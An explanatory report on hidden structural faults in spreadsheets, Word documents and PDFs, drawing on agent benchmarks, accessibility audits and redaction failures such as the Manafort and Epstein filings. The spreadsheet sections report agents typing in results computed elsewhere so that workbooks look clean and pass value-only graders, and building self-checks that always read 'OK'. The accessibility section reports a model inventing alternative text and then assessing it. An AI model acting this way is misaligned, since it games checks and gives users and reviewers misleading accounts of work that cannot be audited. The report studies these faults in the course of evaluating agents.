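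A program could run change tests automatically by altering each input in turn, recalculating the workbook and listing the inputs that have no effect. It can also raise false alarms by listing inputs that are linked correctly. In the loan example, debt is $10 million and earnings are $2.2 million, a ratio of 4.55. Lowering earnings to $2.1 million raises the ratio to 4.76, but the interest rate doesn't change because the ratio was already above four. The tester would have to raise earnings to, say, $2.6 million to see that the link works.

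### Where modellers put their inputs

Some clients and regulators demand working formulas, but professional modellers also have their own reasons for using them. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) guide *Intro to financial modelling part 2* divides a model into inputs, calculations and outputs, often on separate worksheets. ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 5* defines transparency as the effort it takes to understand the trail of inputs and logic behind a cell. In the linked workbook, that trail leads to a labelled ratio, but in the typed workbook it ends at the overheads cell, so nobody can tell where 260,000 came from.

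ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* includes the headings "Make inputs easy to find" and "Avoid duplication". The half-linked workbook breaks both rules because the ratio it uses is typed inside a formula, and changing the second copy on the assumptions sheet has no effect.

Another widely used set of rules, the *FAST Standard 02c* (2019), calls for simple formulas that both modellers and non-modellers can understand. FAST stands for flexible, appropriate, structured and transparent. Modellers who follow it learn to keep constants out of formulas and to keep each formula shorter than their thumb.

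The rules conflict on some points. FAST discourages naming cells (for example, "OverheadRatio"), while Poeltl and colleagues expect names for key assumptions in larger models. Poeltl and colleagues give every agent written house standards, as a firm might give a new employee, so that agents don't have to guess which conventions to follow.

### MBABench's tasks and judge

MBABench tests whether agents can build whole financial models. Its 202 tasks come from two modelling competitions, the Financial Modeling World Cup and ModelOff, and from the training company Wall Street Prep. In one task, the agent reads a scenario about buying a fictional company, Macrohard. It must then build a linked profit and loss statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, and calculate the investment's rate of return over ten years. The median reference solution has about 2,600 cells and 933 function calls.

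Yen and colleagues rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 6, though no task reached 6. Scope and modelling skill each count for a third of the rating, and financial knowledge and Excel skill each count for a sixth. People can usually do level 2 tasks without deep financial expertise, but recent graduates would need an experienced modeller's help with level 4 tasks.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each workbook with a reference solution and passes or fails it on criteria for accuracy, formulas and format. The formula criteria cover hard-coded values, readability, error handling, ranges and *absolute references*. An absolute reference has dollar signs, as in $B$1, which stop it from shifting when someone copies the formula. Without them, copying the linked workbook's formula one column to the right for next year would point it at the empty cell beside the ratio, and overheads would be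 zero.

Experts checked 408 of the judge's decisions, covering 24 workbooks with 17 criteria each, and agreed with 92% of them. On hard-coded values, they agreed in 21 of the 24 cases. In another test, the researchers planted errors in reference solutions, and the judge detected all five hard-coded values but missed both faults in absolute references. The samples are small, but they suggest that the judge is fairly good at spotting typed-in results and may be worse at predicting what happens when a formula is copied.

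Claude Code with the model Fable 5 had the best average at level 2, 92.4 out of 100. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average at level 4, 72.6. The scores are weighted sums of criteria that cover borders and alignment as well as correct numbers, so a score of 92.4 doesn't mean that 92% of the spreadsheets were correct.

### Right numbers with nothing behind them

Yen and colleagues found that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins for ChatGPT and Claude tended to type in values instead of writing formulas. The values were usually correct. The add-ins did this most on harder tasks, and in an extreme case Claude's add-in typed in an entire model as numbers. The model's 2019 revenue, for example, was a plain number instead of a formula multiplying orders by price.

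In a trading simulation with over 1,000 rows, Claude's web version also calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them into the output columns. The workbook would have passed a check of its values, but the judge failed it because nobody could follow or audit the simulation. In the researchers' own harness, GPT-5.4 typed plain numbers into 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets.

Agents may type in results instead of writing formulas because it is an easier way to produce a clean-looking file. A model can do the whole calculation in Python, and a typed number never displays an error. In a ModelOff task called "Going Around in Circles", interest depends on debt, which depends on interest. Claude's web version wrote 1,782 formulas and got 1,044 #VALUE! errors. It then tried to do the calculation in Python, but the session crashed before it finished. An agent that checks only for visible errors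 could remove them all by pasting in the results.

The opposite fault is putting too much into one formula. Claude's add-in often wrote what Yen and colleagues call "mega-formulas", which usually worked but were hard to check. In the loan example, a clear workbook has separate rows for the ratio of debt to earnings, the extra interest and the total rate. If someone leaves a digit out of the earnings, the ratio jumps to 45.5 and a reviewer is likely to notice. If the whole calculation is in one cell, the reviewer sees only the final amount. Someone has to read the formula to find this fault, because a long formula with the right references updates correctly and passes a change test.

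The number of formulas is a poor measure of how well a spreadsheet is built. For an easy mortgage task, the reference solution uses 8,006 formulas to follow the loan through 180 months. Agents used Excel's payment function and needed only 49 to 305 formulas. Yen and colleagues count this against the agents because the function fails if the interest rate varies. But for a fixed-rate loan, it gives the right payment and is much easier to check.

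### SpreadsheetBench and its altered workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of testing spreadsheet agents on changed data. Its 912 questions come from Excel forums and blogs, where some of the posted solutions worked only on the poster's own example. For most questions, annotators therefore made two altered copies of the workbook, focusing on awkward cases such as a cell that should contain zero but is empty. This gave the benchmark 2,729 workbooks, about three per question.

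The model writes one program for each question, and the grader runs it on every version of the workbook. The *soft* score is the average share of versions the program gets right, and the *hard* score is the share of questions where it gets every version right. A program that works on two out of three versions gets 0.67 on the soft score and zero on the hard one. GPT-4o had a soft score of 18.35% and a hard score of 15.02%.

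This tests the model's program but not the workbook it produces. Suppose the question asks for overheads. A program that always writes 260,000 fails when the grader supplies a version with revenue of 1,200,000. A program that multiplies revenue by 0.26 in Python and writes the answer as a plain number passes on both versions, but the user still gets a typed-in number that won't change with next month's revenue. Ma and colleagues allow any method because they compare only the results.

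Scores have risen considerably since then. The benchmark's website lists a top score of 70.48% on the original questions. Shortcut worked with the original researchers on *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), which keeps 400 of those questions after experts clarified or removed ambiguous ones. The vendor GPT for Work reports 92.5% on that set in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. These scores measure only whether the values are correct. Shortcut acknowledges this limit and calls automatic grading of formulas and maintainability an open problem.

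Scoring only the values in a spreadsheet matters more when developers use the benchmark to improve agents. *SkillSpec* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly revises an agent's written instructions and keeps a revision only if it raises the agent's score. SpreadsheetBench is one of its six test sets. On that benchmark, an instruction to write formulas has no advantage over one to calculate in Python and paste the answer. It may even lower the score, because the Python library openpyxl saves formulas without their results. If nobody recalculates the file, a grader that reads the stored results finds none.

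### What newer graders compare

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 longer tasks, averaging 12 worksheets each. Except for charts, a task counts as correct only if every cell matches the reference workbook. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall accuracy, 34.89%, but solved only 12% of the debugging tasks, in which the agent must find and repair planted errors.

One of the ten types of planted error is "Embedded Hardcodes", constants typed into formulas where there should be references to input cells. The published grading rule compares calculated values, so a typed 0.26 would match without being fixed if the correct ratio was 0.26. But the best model matched only 39.5% of the cells for this error type. Either many of the planted constants also gave wrong results, or the grader was stricter than the published rule.

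A stricter grader can make the opposite mistake and penalize a useful formula. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a debugging task in which an agent had to "audit and fix" a workbook for a company buyout. The agent corrected all 21 cells it was supposed to change. It also replaced a typed interest rate of 0.053 with a formula that added its two components, 0.018 and 0.035. The value stayed the same and the workbook became easier to update, but the grader compared formulas and counted the change as damage. The agent failed because only 4,390 of the 4,436 cells that were supposed to stay the same matched.

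Checking a formula together with its result avoids both mistakes. *DUET* (2026) instructs the grader to do this, and to fail a formula that looks right but gives the wrong value. Agents can check their own work in a similar way. *Skill Transfer* (2026) includes a checklist that has the agent confirm that cells still contain formulas when a workbook is meant to update.

| Benchmark | Checks values | Checks formulas | Tests changed inputs |
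|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Yes | No | On the model's program, but not on the finished workbook |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | Yes | No | Not on the finished workbook |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Yes | Not under its published rule | No |
| MBABench | Yes | Yes, with a language model as judge | No; the judge has to predict the effect |
| MBABench-2.0 | Yes, and rejects typed numerical answers | Yes, with fixed rules and a language model | Includes a criterion for errors under extreme but plausible inputs |

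People can also grade the files. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) grades popular custom versions of ChatGPT on criteria that include working formulas and good spreadsheet design.

### When a correct typed answer fails

MBABench-2.0 (Poeltl et al.) treats a typed numerical answer as wrong even if the number is right, because nobody can verify how the agent got it. The benchmark has 101 new tasks and 129 criteria, 105 to 126 of which apply to any one task. To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and can break only a few of the other criteria. This tolerance is mainly meant to absorb the judge's mistakes, but a workbook with a constant inside a formula can still pass because of it.

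The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. Bad construction explains only part of the failures, since no agent got the numbers right on more than 59% of the medium and harder tasks. The true share of acceptable workbooks may be lower than 16%, because the judge missed about 11% of the violations that experts found.

A spreadsheet can give correct answers and still be hard to reuse. In one task, an agent has to model a company day by day for ten years and answer 130 questions about it. Only Fable 5.1, working in Claude Cowork, answered them all correctly. But it failed the task because it hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its spreadsheet broke when important inputs changed substantially. Of the 14 agents that ran outside the researchers' own harness, 11 hard-coded the timeline. If the company postponed its plans by a year, someone would have to rework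 those spreadsheets by hand.

A workbook's own error checks aren't reliable evidence that it works. In one attempt, Grok 4.6 included a cell that showed "OK" as long as no check showed "FAIL". A broken check showed #VALUE! instead, so the cell still showed "OK". GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it was between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average.

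### How people compare

People also build spreadsheets that break when the data changes. Ma and colleagues had four Excel experts answer 50 of the forum questions, each with three versions of the workbook containing different data, and required them to write formulas or macros instead of typing the answers. Their solutions gave the right results on 107 of the 150 workbooks, but worked on all three versions for only 31 questions, so for at least seven questions they worked on some versions and failed on others. Flawed questions probably caused some of the failures, since Shortcut later found that over half of the original tasks needed changes before a program could score them reliably.

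An unclear spreadsheet can be expensive even when its arithmetic is right. Poeltl and colleagues cite Barclays' 2008 purchase of assets from Lehman Brothers, in which an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 more assets than it intended. Hard-coding is also a known problem in spreadsheets made by people. *SpreadsheetBench 2* includes embedded hardcodes among its ten error types, which experts based on mistakes they had seen in real financial models and accounts.

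None of this shows whether agents type in results more often than people do. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to measure a human pass rate because it would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. That is a fair reason not to base the pass mark on human performance, but a firm deciding whether to let an agent build its models needs this comparison. It could measure the human pass rate under conditions that match its own staff and review process.

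## Word documents and PDFs without headings or tags

A Word heading can have much the same fault as a typed total in a spreadsheet. If an author selects the line "Termination" and makes it large and bold, the page looks the same as if they had applied the Heading 1 style. But Word stores the line as an ordinary paragraph with big letters and doesn't treat it as a heading.

### One heading in Word, in a PDF and in a screen reader

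Suppose "Termination", on page 30 of a 40-page supplier contract, is formatted as bold text instead of with a heading style. It won't appear in Word's navigation pane or the automatic table of contents. An author who notices the gap might type the missing entry into the contents list, but Word removes it the next time somebody rebuilds the list. Styles also control formatting throughout a document, as a slide master does in a deck, so an edit to Heading 1 doesn't change headings that are only bold.

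When Word exports the contract as a PDF with its accessibility option switched on, it turns heading styles into heading tags, which are labels stored alongside the visible page. The bold line "Termination" gets a paragraph tag instead, so people who use a screen reader's single-key command to jump between headings will skip it. If 12,000 words come before the clause, a screen reader speaking 300 words a minute takes 40 minutes to reach it. The user can search for "termination", but a contract may use that word many times before the clause.

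Someone can add the missing tag to the PDF by hand. But *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) points out that later edits to the source document mean tagging the whole PDF again, so it is usually better to fix the style in Word.

### Inserting a clause

The contract has 12 clauses and 15 references such as "subject to clause 9". Nine of these point to clause 5 or later. A lawyer now inserts a clause after clause 4.

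If the author typed all the numbers, the lawyer has to renumber eight clauses and correct nine references. An uncorrected reference is easy to overlook, because "subject to clause 9" still reads normally but now refers to what was clause 8.

With automatic numbering, Word renumbers the clauses immediately. If the author also inserted the references with Word's cross-reference command, each one is a *field*, which stores a link to its target and the number from its last update. The contract can show old numbers until someone updates the fields, but a single command updates them all.

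The most dangerous contract has automatic clause numbers but typed references, the same problem as in the half-linked workbook. When the clauses renumber, the typed references stay the same, so all nine are now wrong. A tester can find this by inserting a clause, updating the fields and checking whether each reference still matches the intended clause.

### Tags, reading order and alternative text

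A PDF page consists mainly of drawing instructions that put letters and pictures at fixed positions. The tags form a separate tree. Each tag has a type, such as H1 for a main heading, P for a paragraph or TD for a table cell, and points to a piece of the page's content. *Accessible Digital Documents* (Pfingstl, 2025) explains that assistive technology can't use the page content directly and relies on the tags for content type and reading order.

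*Reading order* is the order of the tags, regardless of where the text appears on the page. On a page with two columns, the tags should cover the whole left column before the right one. If the tags go straight across the page, a screen reader user hears a line from one column and then a line from the other.

*Alternative text* is a written description attached to a picture. A useful description of the chart on the sales slide would be "Sales by region: North 46, South 35, East 27", not just "chart".

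Changing a tag doesn't change the drawing instructions, so the page looks the same whether its tags are right, wrong or missing.

A scanned page is usually one large image, with no text that software can search or read aloud. Text recognition software can add an invisible layer of words to the scan. This makes the page searchable, but its headings and table cells remain unmarked until somebody tags them. Doubrov (2025), in *Tagged PDF in the Wild*, examined about 15.2 million PDFs from the web and found 1.6 million whose pages contained only images.

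### What the standards require

The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Many organisations also apply them to documents, and two WCAG criteria cover the faults above.

Criterion 1.3.1, "Info and Relationships", requires that any structure a reader can see is also available to software or stated in the text. A bold line that looks like a heading but isn't tagged as one fails this criterion. Criterion 1.4.5, "Images of Text", requires real text wherever it can achieve the same look, except for logos, other cases where the exact appearance is essential, and images that users can customise. A scanned letter about a tax bill would normally fail even with a perfect text description, because the letter itself is still an image.

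PDF/UA is a standard for the PDF format, and the "UA" stands for "universal accessibility". Its first part builds on PDF 1.7. The second builds on PDF 2.0 and has stricter rules on how tags can be nested. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) uses the first part for its example file because more validators and readers support it.

A companion document, the Matterhorn Protocol, lists the possible ways to fail the first part of PDF/UA and separates failures that software can detect from those that need human judgment. Software can easily detect that a document jumps from H1 to H3, but it has much more difficulty determining whether a line tagged as a paragraph should have been a heading. *Towards More Accessible Scientific PDFs for People with Visual Impairments* (2025) notes that audits based on machine checks don't show whether all headings are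 tagged correctly.

### The law and its deadlines

A 2024 rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires US state and local governments to make their web content and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 level AA, which includes both criteria above. Larger governments originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave all of these governments another year.

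| Government | Old deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller population, or a special district | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

Nordqvist (2026), in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*, was still reporting the new dates on 28 November 2026.

The Department of Justice gave AI as one of its reasons for the delay. It had expected technology to make compliance easier, but concluded that generative AI can't yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It also noted that governments have been using AI to produce large amounts of new content that may be inaccessible. Disability groups opposed any delay, and one argued that the rule had already been under consideration for 14 years. The Department accepts that during the extra year some people will have to request accessible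 documents and wait for them.

The Department may propose amendments during the extension, so the requirements could change as well as the dates. In the meantime, governments still have their existing duty to make their services accessible.

The rule treats documents in use differently from historical ones. According to *ADA Title II and PDFs* (Groves, 2025), a government has to fix a PDF that people need for a current service, such as a building permit application.

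The European Accessibility Act (Directive 2019/882) has applied in the European Union since 28 June 2025. vendo's *Factsheet EAA*, a vendor's summary in German, explains that companies serving consumers must make accessible the PDFs they use as part of a product or service, such as invoices, bank statements and contracts. The smallest businesses are exempt.

Accessibility isn't the same as editability. A customer can listen to a well-tagged bank statement without being able to change anything in it.

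### How many published PDFs pass

The newest large audit, Ludwig's *Only 9.5% PAC-compliant*, covers 69,944 PDFs that German public bodies published between 2018 and 2025. In an automatic test based on PDF/UA and WCAG, 37.4% of the files had no tags, 53.1% had tags but also errors, and 9.5% passed, which is about 15% of the tagged files.

Kumar and Wang (2024), in *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs*, ran Adobe's checker on 19,997 papers published between 2014 and 2023. Three-quarters met none of the main criteria, according to Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*. The General Services Administration collects results for US federal agencies' most-viewed documents. Its *Findings* for the 2025 financial year list failures of criterion 1.3.1 among the five most common defects in them.

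| Source | Documents | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig | 69,944 German public-sector PDFs | Automatic PDF/UA and WCAG checks | 9.5% passed |
| Kumar and Wang | 19,997 scholarly PDFs | Adobe's checker | 12.6% had tags; 8.5% passed on alternative text |
| GSA | Up to ten top documents from each of 45 US agencies | Agencies' own tests against federal standards | 37% fully conformed |
| Doubrov | About 15.2 million web PDFs | Rules for nesting tags | 44% of tagged files complied |

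These rates aren't directly comparable. The agencies' result covers a few prominent documents, and 15 of the 60 agencies didn't test any. GSA's *Executive Summary* reports that about half the agencies don't test routinely. Even figures based on similar checks can differ. Pfingstl cites a German federal report in which 4.35% of PDFs passed in 2024, while Ludwig gives 9–12% for most years since 2018.

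A strict pass rate can make documents look worse than they are. A missing document title can fail a PDF that is otherwise easy to use, and titles were among the most common problems in the German audit. Ludwig, who works for axes4, the maker of the testing software, reports that over 73% of PDFs exported from Word with axes4's own tool passed. The tool may well help, but organisations that buy it probably also care more about accessibility than most.

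*Dual Lab Launches Quarterly Reports on PDF Accessibility Trends* (Katash, 2026) reports that the tagged share of newly created web PDFs passed 50% in July 2025. But some tags are of little use. One 495-page file in Doubrov's collection has 11.7 million tags, or about 23,700 per page.

Doubrov also compared table tags with an AI model's judgment of where the tables were, and the two agreed on 57% of the tagged tables. A human check of 500 tables found the model right on 77% and wrong on 13%, with the rest impossible to judge. Some of the disagreements probably come from authors who used tables to arrange text on the page, and a screen reader may announce that text as rows and columns of data.

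### Tags that are present but wrong

Automatic checkers reliably find a missing set of tags, but they often miss tags that don't match the page. In *PDFa11yMut*, Jain (2026) tested this by planting faults in five PDFs that had passed the checkers PAC, Adobe Acrobat and veraPDF. She made 23 altered copies, each with one type of fault, then confirmed that the fault was present and the pages looked unchanged.

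| Planted fault | PAC | Acrobat | veraPDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring items, such as steps in a list, in the wrong order | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A visible heading or other item missing from the tags | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A heading at the wrong level | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A tag that points to the wrong text | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pieces of one paragraph or list item in reverse order | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

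PAC found 4 of the 23 faults, and the other two checkers found 5 each. These totals depend on the mix of faults, because all three would have found every fault in a test with only wrong heading levels.

A program can find a skipped heading level from the tags alone. To find two steps in the wrong order, it has to compare the tags with the page and determine which step should come first. In one of Jain's examples, the page shows "submit the form" followed by "wait for confirmation", but a screen reader reads them in reverse. The one wrong association that Acrobat and veraPDF detected also broke the rules for how list tags fit together, which is probably why they detected it.

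The missing headings are more surprising, because the Matterhorn Protocol has a checkpoint for untagged content. A heading made from bold text could be even harder to catch, because it is tagged as a paragraph, which is valid. Some checkers warn if a document has no headings, but a single real heading could be enough to avoid that warning.

Jain doesn't treat every miss as an error by the checker, since Acrobat, for example, leaves reading order for the user to check by hand. The problem comes when an organisation skips that check and treats a clean automatic report as proof that the document is accessible.

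Accessibility checkers can also fail good files. When Kumar and colleagues compared five checkers, PAC 2024 often failed well-tagged documents because decorative table borders had no tags, although the guidelines exempt decoration.

### AI models as accessibility judges

A language model given both the page and the tags could in principle find some of the faults that checkers miss. Kumar and colleagues tested five models from early 2025 on 125 versions of 35 scholarly PDFs. Each version met a criterion, broke it, lacked the relevant feature, or came without the information needed to judge it, in which case the right answer was "cannot tell". An accessibility specialist checked the expected answers.

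GPT-4-Turbo had the best average accuracy, 85%, and Llama 3.2 had the worst, 42%. Claude 3.5 judged reading order correctly in all 15 documents used for that criterion, while none of the five checkers could properly assess it. This evidence is promising but weak because the sample was so small. The models were worse at judging alternative text, where GPT-4-Turbo scored 70% and the others 40–50%.

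The "cannot tell" cases matter most for graders that are given only the rendered page. The researchers created these cases for heading and list tags by giving the models pictures of the pages without the tags. Across all seven criteria, GPT-4-Turbo recognised 97% of such cases, Claude 3.5 recognised 43% and Llama 3.2 recognised none. In 32% of them, Claude made up alternative text and then assessed that text. A judge like this could report in detail on a file's structure without having been shown any of it.

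All five models are now old, and current ones may be much better at indicating when they lack information. Jain's 23 files would be a useful test for them because each has a known fault but looks the same as the original.

Models can also suggest repairs. Kumar and colleagues sampled only nine recommendations per model and found that more than 85% of those from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were specific and technically correct. One recommendation specified which cells in a table on page 3 needed header tags. The researchers didn't test whether a model could carry out the advice.

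Repair should be easier if the software can use the original document. *SCS Researchers Take Aim at Bridging Long-Standing PDF Accessibility Gaps* (Lindahl, 2026) describes iTagPDF, a Carnegie Mellon University system for papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science. It adds tags based on both the page layout and the LaTeX source, where authors normally mark section headings with a command. If a Word file's headings are only bold text, they aren't marked as headings, so a repair tool would have to infer them from the size and position of each line.

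### Whether agents use Word's own lists and styles

An agent can avoid much of this repair work by building the Word file properly. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make edits in a form that Word recognises. Each of its 642 cases has a document, an instruction and a reference version that Word produced. After the agent finishes, a program opens the result in Word and reads the properties of the relevant objects.

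For a real list, those properties include each item's number and level. If the agent types "1." and "2." in front of two ordinary paragraphs, the page may look like the reference, but Word has no list to renumber and the agent fails the case. The program also checks that the agent did not change specified parts of the document.

Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the cases, and the other seven agents passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Three human participants averaged 82.8%. Every agent scored 3.2 to 19.1 percentage points lower when a request combined several edits. The participants' average fell from 85.2% on single edits to 69.4% on combined ones, a larger drop than Opus 5's.

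The benchmark counts a missing file as a failure, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the agents imitated lists or styles. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no document in 41.7% of cases and passed 56.5%, so nearly all the documents it did return were correct, though these may have been the easier cases. Opus 5 returned 59 valid but incorrect documents, and 39% of the errors in them were wrong settings, such as the wrong number format for footnotes.

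*WordEval* tests whether an agent can make a proper edit when the instruction specifies it, but not whether the agent would choose heading styles when simply asked to write a contract. *WordInferBench* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because agents have to infer the right formatting from the rest of the document. Its 92 tasks cover paragraphs, lists and tables in documents from the web.

*DeskCraft* (2026) includes a longer task in which an agent revises a company policy by restyling the title, putting the section headings in capitals, standardising the body text, and adding a confidentiality notice and document details. The grader compares the title, heading and body styles with those in a reference document, so it can catch an agent that changes how a heading looks but loses its style.

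In all these tasks, the agent starts with an existing document. To test how well it builds a new one, a grader could ask for a long contract, list the lines that look like headings and check the style of each. The grader could then insert a clause and update the fields to see whether the numbers, contents list and references are still right.

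## Redacted PDFs with the text still underneath

Most structural defects make a file harder to reuse because something useful is missing, whereas a badly redacted PDF still contains something that should have been removed. If someone only draws a black rectangle over a name, the page looks properly censored, but the name is still in the file and anyone can copy it out.

### What the file stores under a black box

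Suppose a PDF contains the line "The payment went to Jane Alder on 3 May", and the name is confidential. A PDF viewer carries out a page's drawing instructions in order, so later marks cover earlier ones. If the author only draws a box over the name, the instructions are roughly these:

1. Choose a font and go to the start of the line.
2. Show "The payment went to Jane Alder on 3 May".
3. Fill a black rectangle at the position of the name.

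Copying the line gives the words from step 2, because the rectangle in step 3 doesn't affect them. Artifex's *Unmasking Fake Redactions With PyMuPDF*, a software vendor's guide, shows how to detect the fault by checking whether each black rectangle covers text that comes earlier in the instructions.

A proper redaction changes step 2. The tool deletes the letters of the name, usually leaves a gap of the same width so that "on 3 May" doesn't move, and then draws the box. The two pages look identical until a tester runs a change test by deleting the box and rendering the page again. The badly redacted file then shows the name, and the properly redacted one shows a gap.

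Removing the name from the page isn't always enough, because it may also be stored elsewhere in the file. Free Law Project, a US nonprofit that collects court documents, advises people to check the table of contents, the index and the metadata, such as the document's title. A PDF can also contain text in layers that are switched off. A scan may have an invisible layer of text produced by text recognition software, which remains if someone blacks out only the image.

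Some PDF editors save changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves the previous version inside it. A name removed properly from the current version could still be in the old one. Artifex's *OCR and PDF Redactions* describes redaction software with a separate "sanitize" step that removes metadata. A complete redaction also has to remove the information from hidden layers and old versions.

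### The Manafort filing

Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, pleaded guilty to two conspiracy charges in September 2018 and agreed to cooperate with the special counsel, Robert Mueller. Prosecutors later accused him of lying to them. His lawyers filed their response under seal on 7 January 2019, and Talking Points Memo reported that the judge required a redacted version for the public.

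That version appeared the next day. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019), the Guardian reporter Jon Swaine noticed that he could copy the text under its black bars into a new document.

According to BuzzFeed News' *Paul Manafort's Lawyers Tried To Redact A Court Filing*, the hidden passages showed that prosecutors had accused Manafort of lying about sharing 2016 polling data with Konstantin Kilimnik. Kilimnik was a former business partner whom the FBI reportedly linked to Russian intelligence. Manafort also acknowledged meeting him in Madrid and said they might have discussed a peace plan for Ukraine. The lawyers' mistake made public the details of the alleged lies, which Mueller's office had redacted in its own filing a month earlier.

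Fleishman (2019), in *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump's Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data*, attributed the failure to black bars laid over the PDF. Columbia Journalism Review suggested that someone had either highlighted the passages in black in Word or marked them with Adobe Acrobat's redaction tool without applying the marks. A corrected filing replaced the first within an hour, according to The Hill's *Manafort suspected of sharing polling data with associate linked to Russian intelligence*, but reporters already had the text.

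Black highlighting used to be a reasonable way to redact text. As a user on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out, people would cover the words, print the page and send out the paper. Printing left the hidden text behind, so nobody had to think about removing it. When someone sends the file instead, the text is still in it.

### The Epstein files

On 19 December 2025, the US Justice Department began publishing records about the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. The release soon grew to nearly 30,000 documents, according to Mediaite's *DOJ Redactions of Some Epstein Files Easily Revealed With Copy and Paste*. Readers found that they could copy blacked-out text from some of them.

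The clearest example is a complaint in which the US Virgin Islands sought damages from Epstein's estate. *DOJ appears to bungle Epstein Files redactions* (Feiner, 2025) dates the complaint to 2022, but *Redacted Material in Some Epstein Files Is Easily Recovered*, a New York Times report that the newsletter justiceforkennedy reposted, dates the lawsuit to 2021.

The text under the boxes included allegations that one of the estate's executors had signed a cheque to an immigration lawyer involved in forced marriages among Epstein's victims, and that the defendants had tried to conceal crimes by paying witnesses large sums. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the second allegation. Both are claims from one side of a civil case, and recovering them from a redacted file doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

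It isn't clear who drew the boxes. The Justice Department published the file, but the complaint was a court document first, so the boxes could date from the lawsuit. Some Hacker News users suspected deliberate sabotage, but a careless redaction would produce the same file.

A department spokesman declined to comment to the Times. In April 2026, the department's inspector general announced an audit of its compliance with the law, according to DW. DW also found survivors' identifying details in the published files and inconsistent redactions in the audio recordings, problems that checking for text under boxes wouldn't find.

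### How common the fault is

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched about 10 million US court documents and found 710 in which the text was still under the boxes. These contained 6,541 supposedly redacted names and about 140,000 hidden words in total.

That is only one document in 14,000, but most court documents have nothing to redact, so the failure rate among redacted documents must be much higher. In an earlier study, from 2011, the computer scientist Timothy Lee ran a program on 1.8 million court documents. It picked out about 2,000, and he found 194 failed redactions, according to ABA Journal's *Tens of Thousands of Pacer Documents Could Have Failed Redactions, Study Suggests*. This suggests a failure rate of about one in ten, but Bland and colleagues found that Lee's method treats every black rectangle as a redaction. Many of the 2,000 may have had nothing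 to hide, which would make the true rate higher.

Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools they found through Google. Two of them, PDFescape Online and PDFzorro in its ordinary mode, left all the text in the file. The developers of both have since fixed the problem.

The researchers found no text under redaction boxes in their three other collections, which came from freedom of information requests, government inspectors general and a national security archive. They had heard that redaction procedures were more robust there.

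### What the gap can reveal

Deleting the text doesn't always protect it, because the gap shows how wide the missing words were. In most fonts an "m" is much wider than an "l", so the width of a deleted name rules out many candidates. PDFs saved from Word can reveal more, since the deleted letters sometimes shift the remaining ones by amounts too small to see.

Bland and colleagues measured the leak in *bits*, each of which halves the number of possible answers. They estimate that a typical PDF from Word reveals about 13 bits of information on a redacted surname. Since 2¹³ is 8,192, that could be enough to identify one employee in a company of 8,000. In a simulation with surnames in 10-point Calibri, saved from Word 2007–2016, the best guess was right about 81% of the time when it took account of how common each name was. A typewriter-style font, in which every letter has the same width,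 reveals only the number of letters.

The results were less dramatic in real documents. The researchers identified 778 vulnerable redactions in the three collections and found at least one matching candidate for 356 of them. In the freedom of information documents, the gap matched a single name in only three cases, and the median number of matches was 494. But a list of 494 names could still identify someone if the reader already knows the person is one of ten colleagues.

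These findings change which method is safest:

| Method | What someone can still recover | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a box over the text | Every word | The redaction has failed |
| Delete the text and leave a gap | The width, and sometimes clues from nearby letters | Short names may be guessable |
| Delete the text and turn the page into a picture | The approximate width | Nobody can search the page, and screen readers have no text |
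| Replace the name in the original document, then make the PDF | Nothing about the name | The text and its layout no longer match the original |

Turning the page into a picture makes a redacted name harder to guess from the width of the gap, because pixels record that width less precisely. In a test with 235,560 names, the gap had an average of 2,017 possible widths in the PDF but only 252 in a picture at 300 dots per inch, so more names shared each width. Running text recognition after the redaction makes the remaining words searchable again.

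The US National Security Agency recommends replacing the name in the original, and Bland and colleagues consider this the most secure option. It isn't always possible, because courts and agencies may need to show that they changed nothing outside the redaction. In that case, the researchers suggest covering more of the surrounding words, or the entire line.

### How x-ray checks a PDF

Free Law Project's *x-ray* is a free program that looks for text under boxes. It combines an object audit with rendering, in four steps:

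1. Find the rectangles on each page.
2. Find any letters stored in the same places.
3. Render each of those areas as an image.
4. Report a bad redaction if the image is all one colour.

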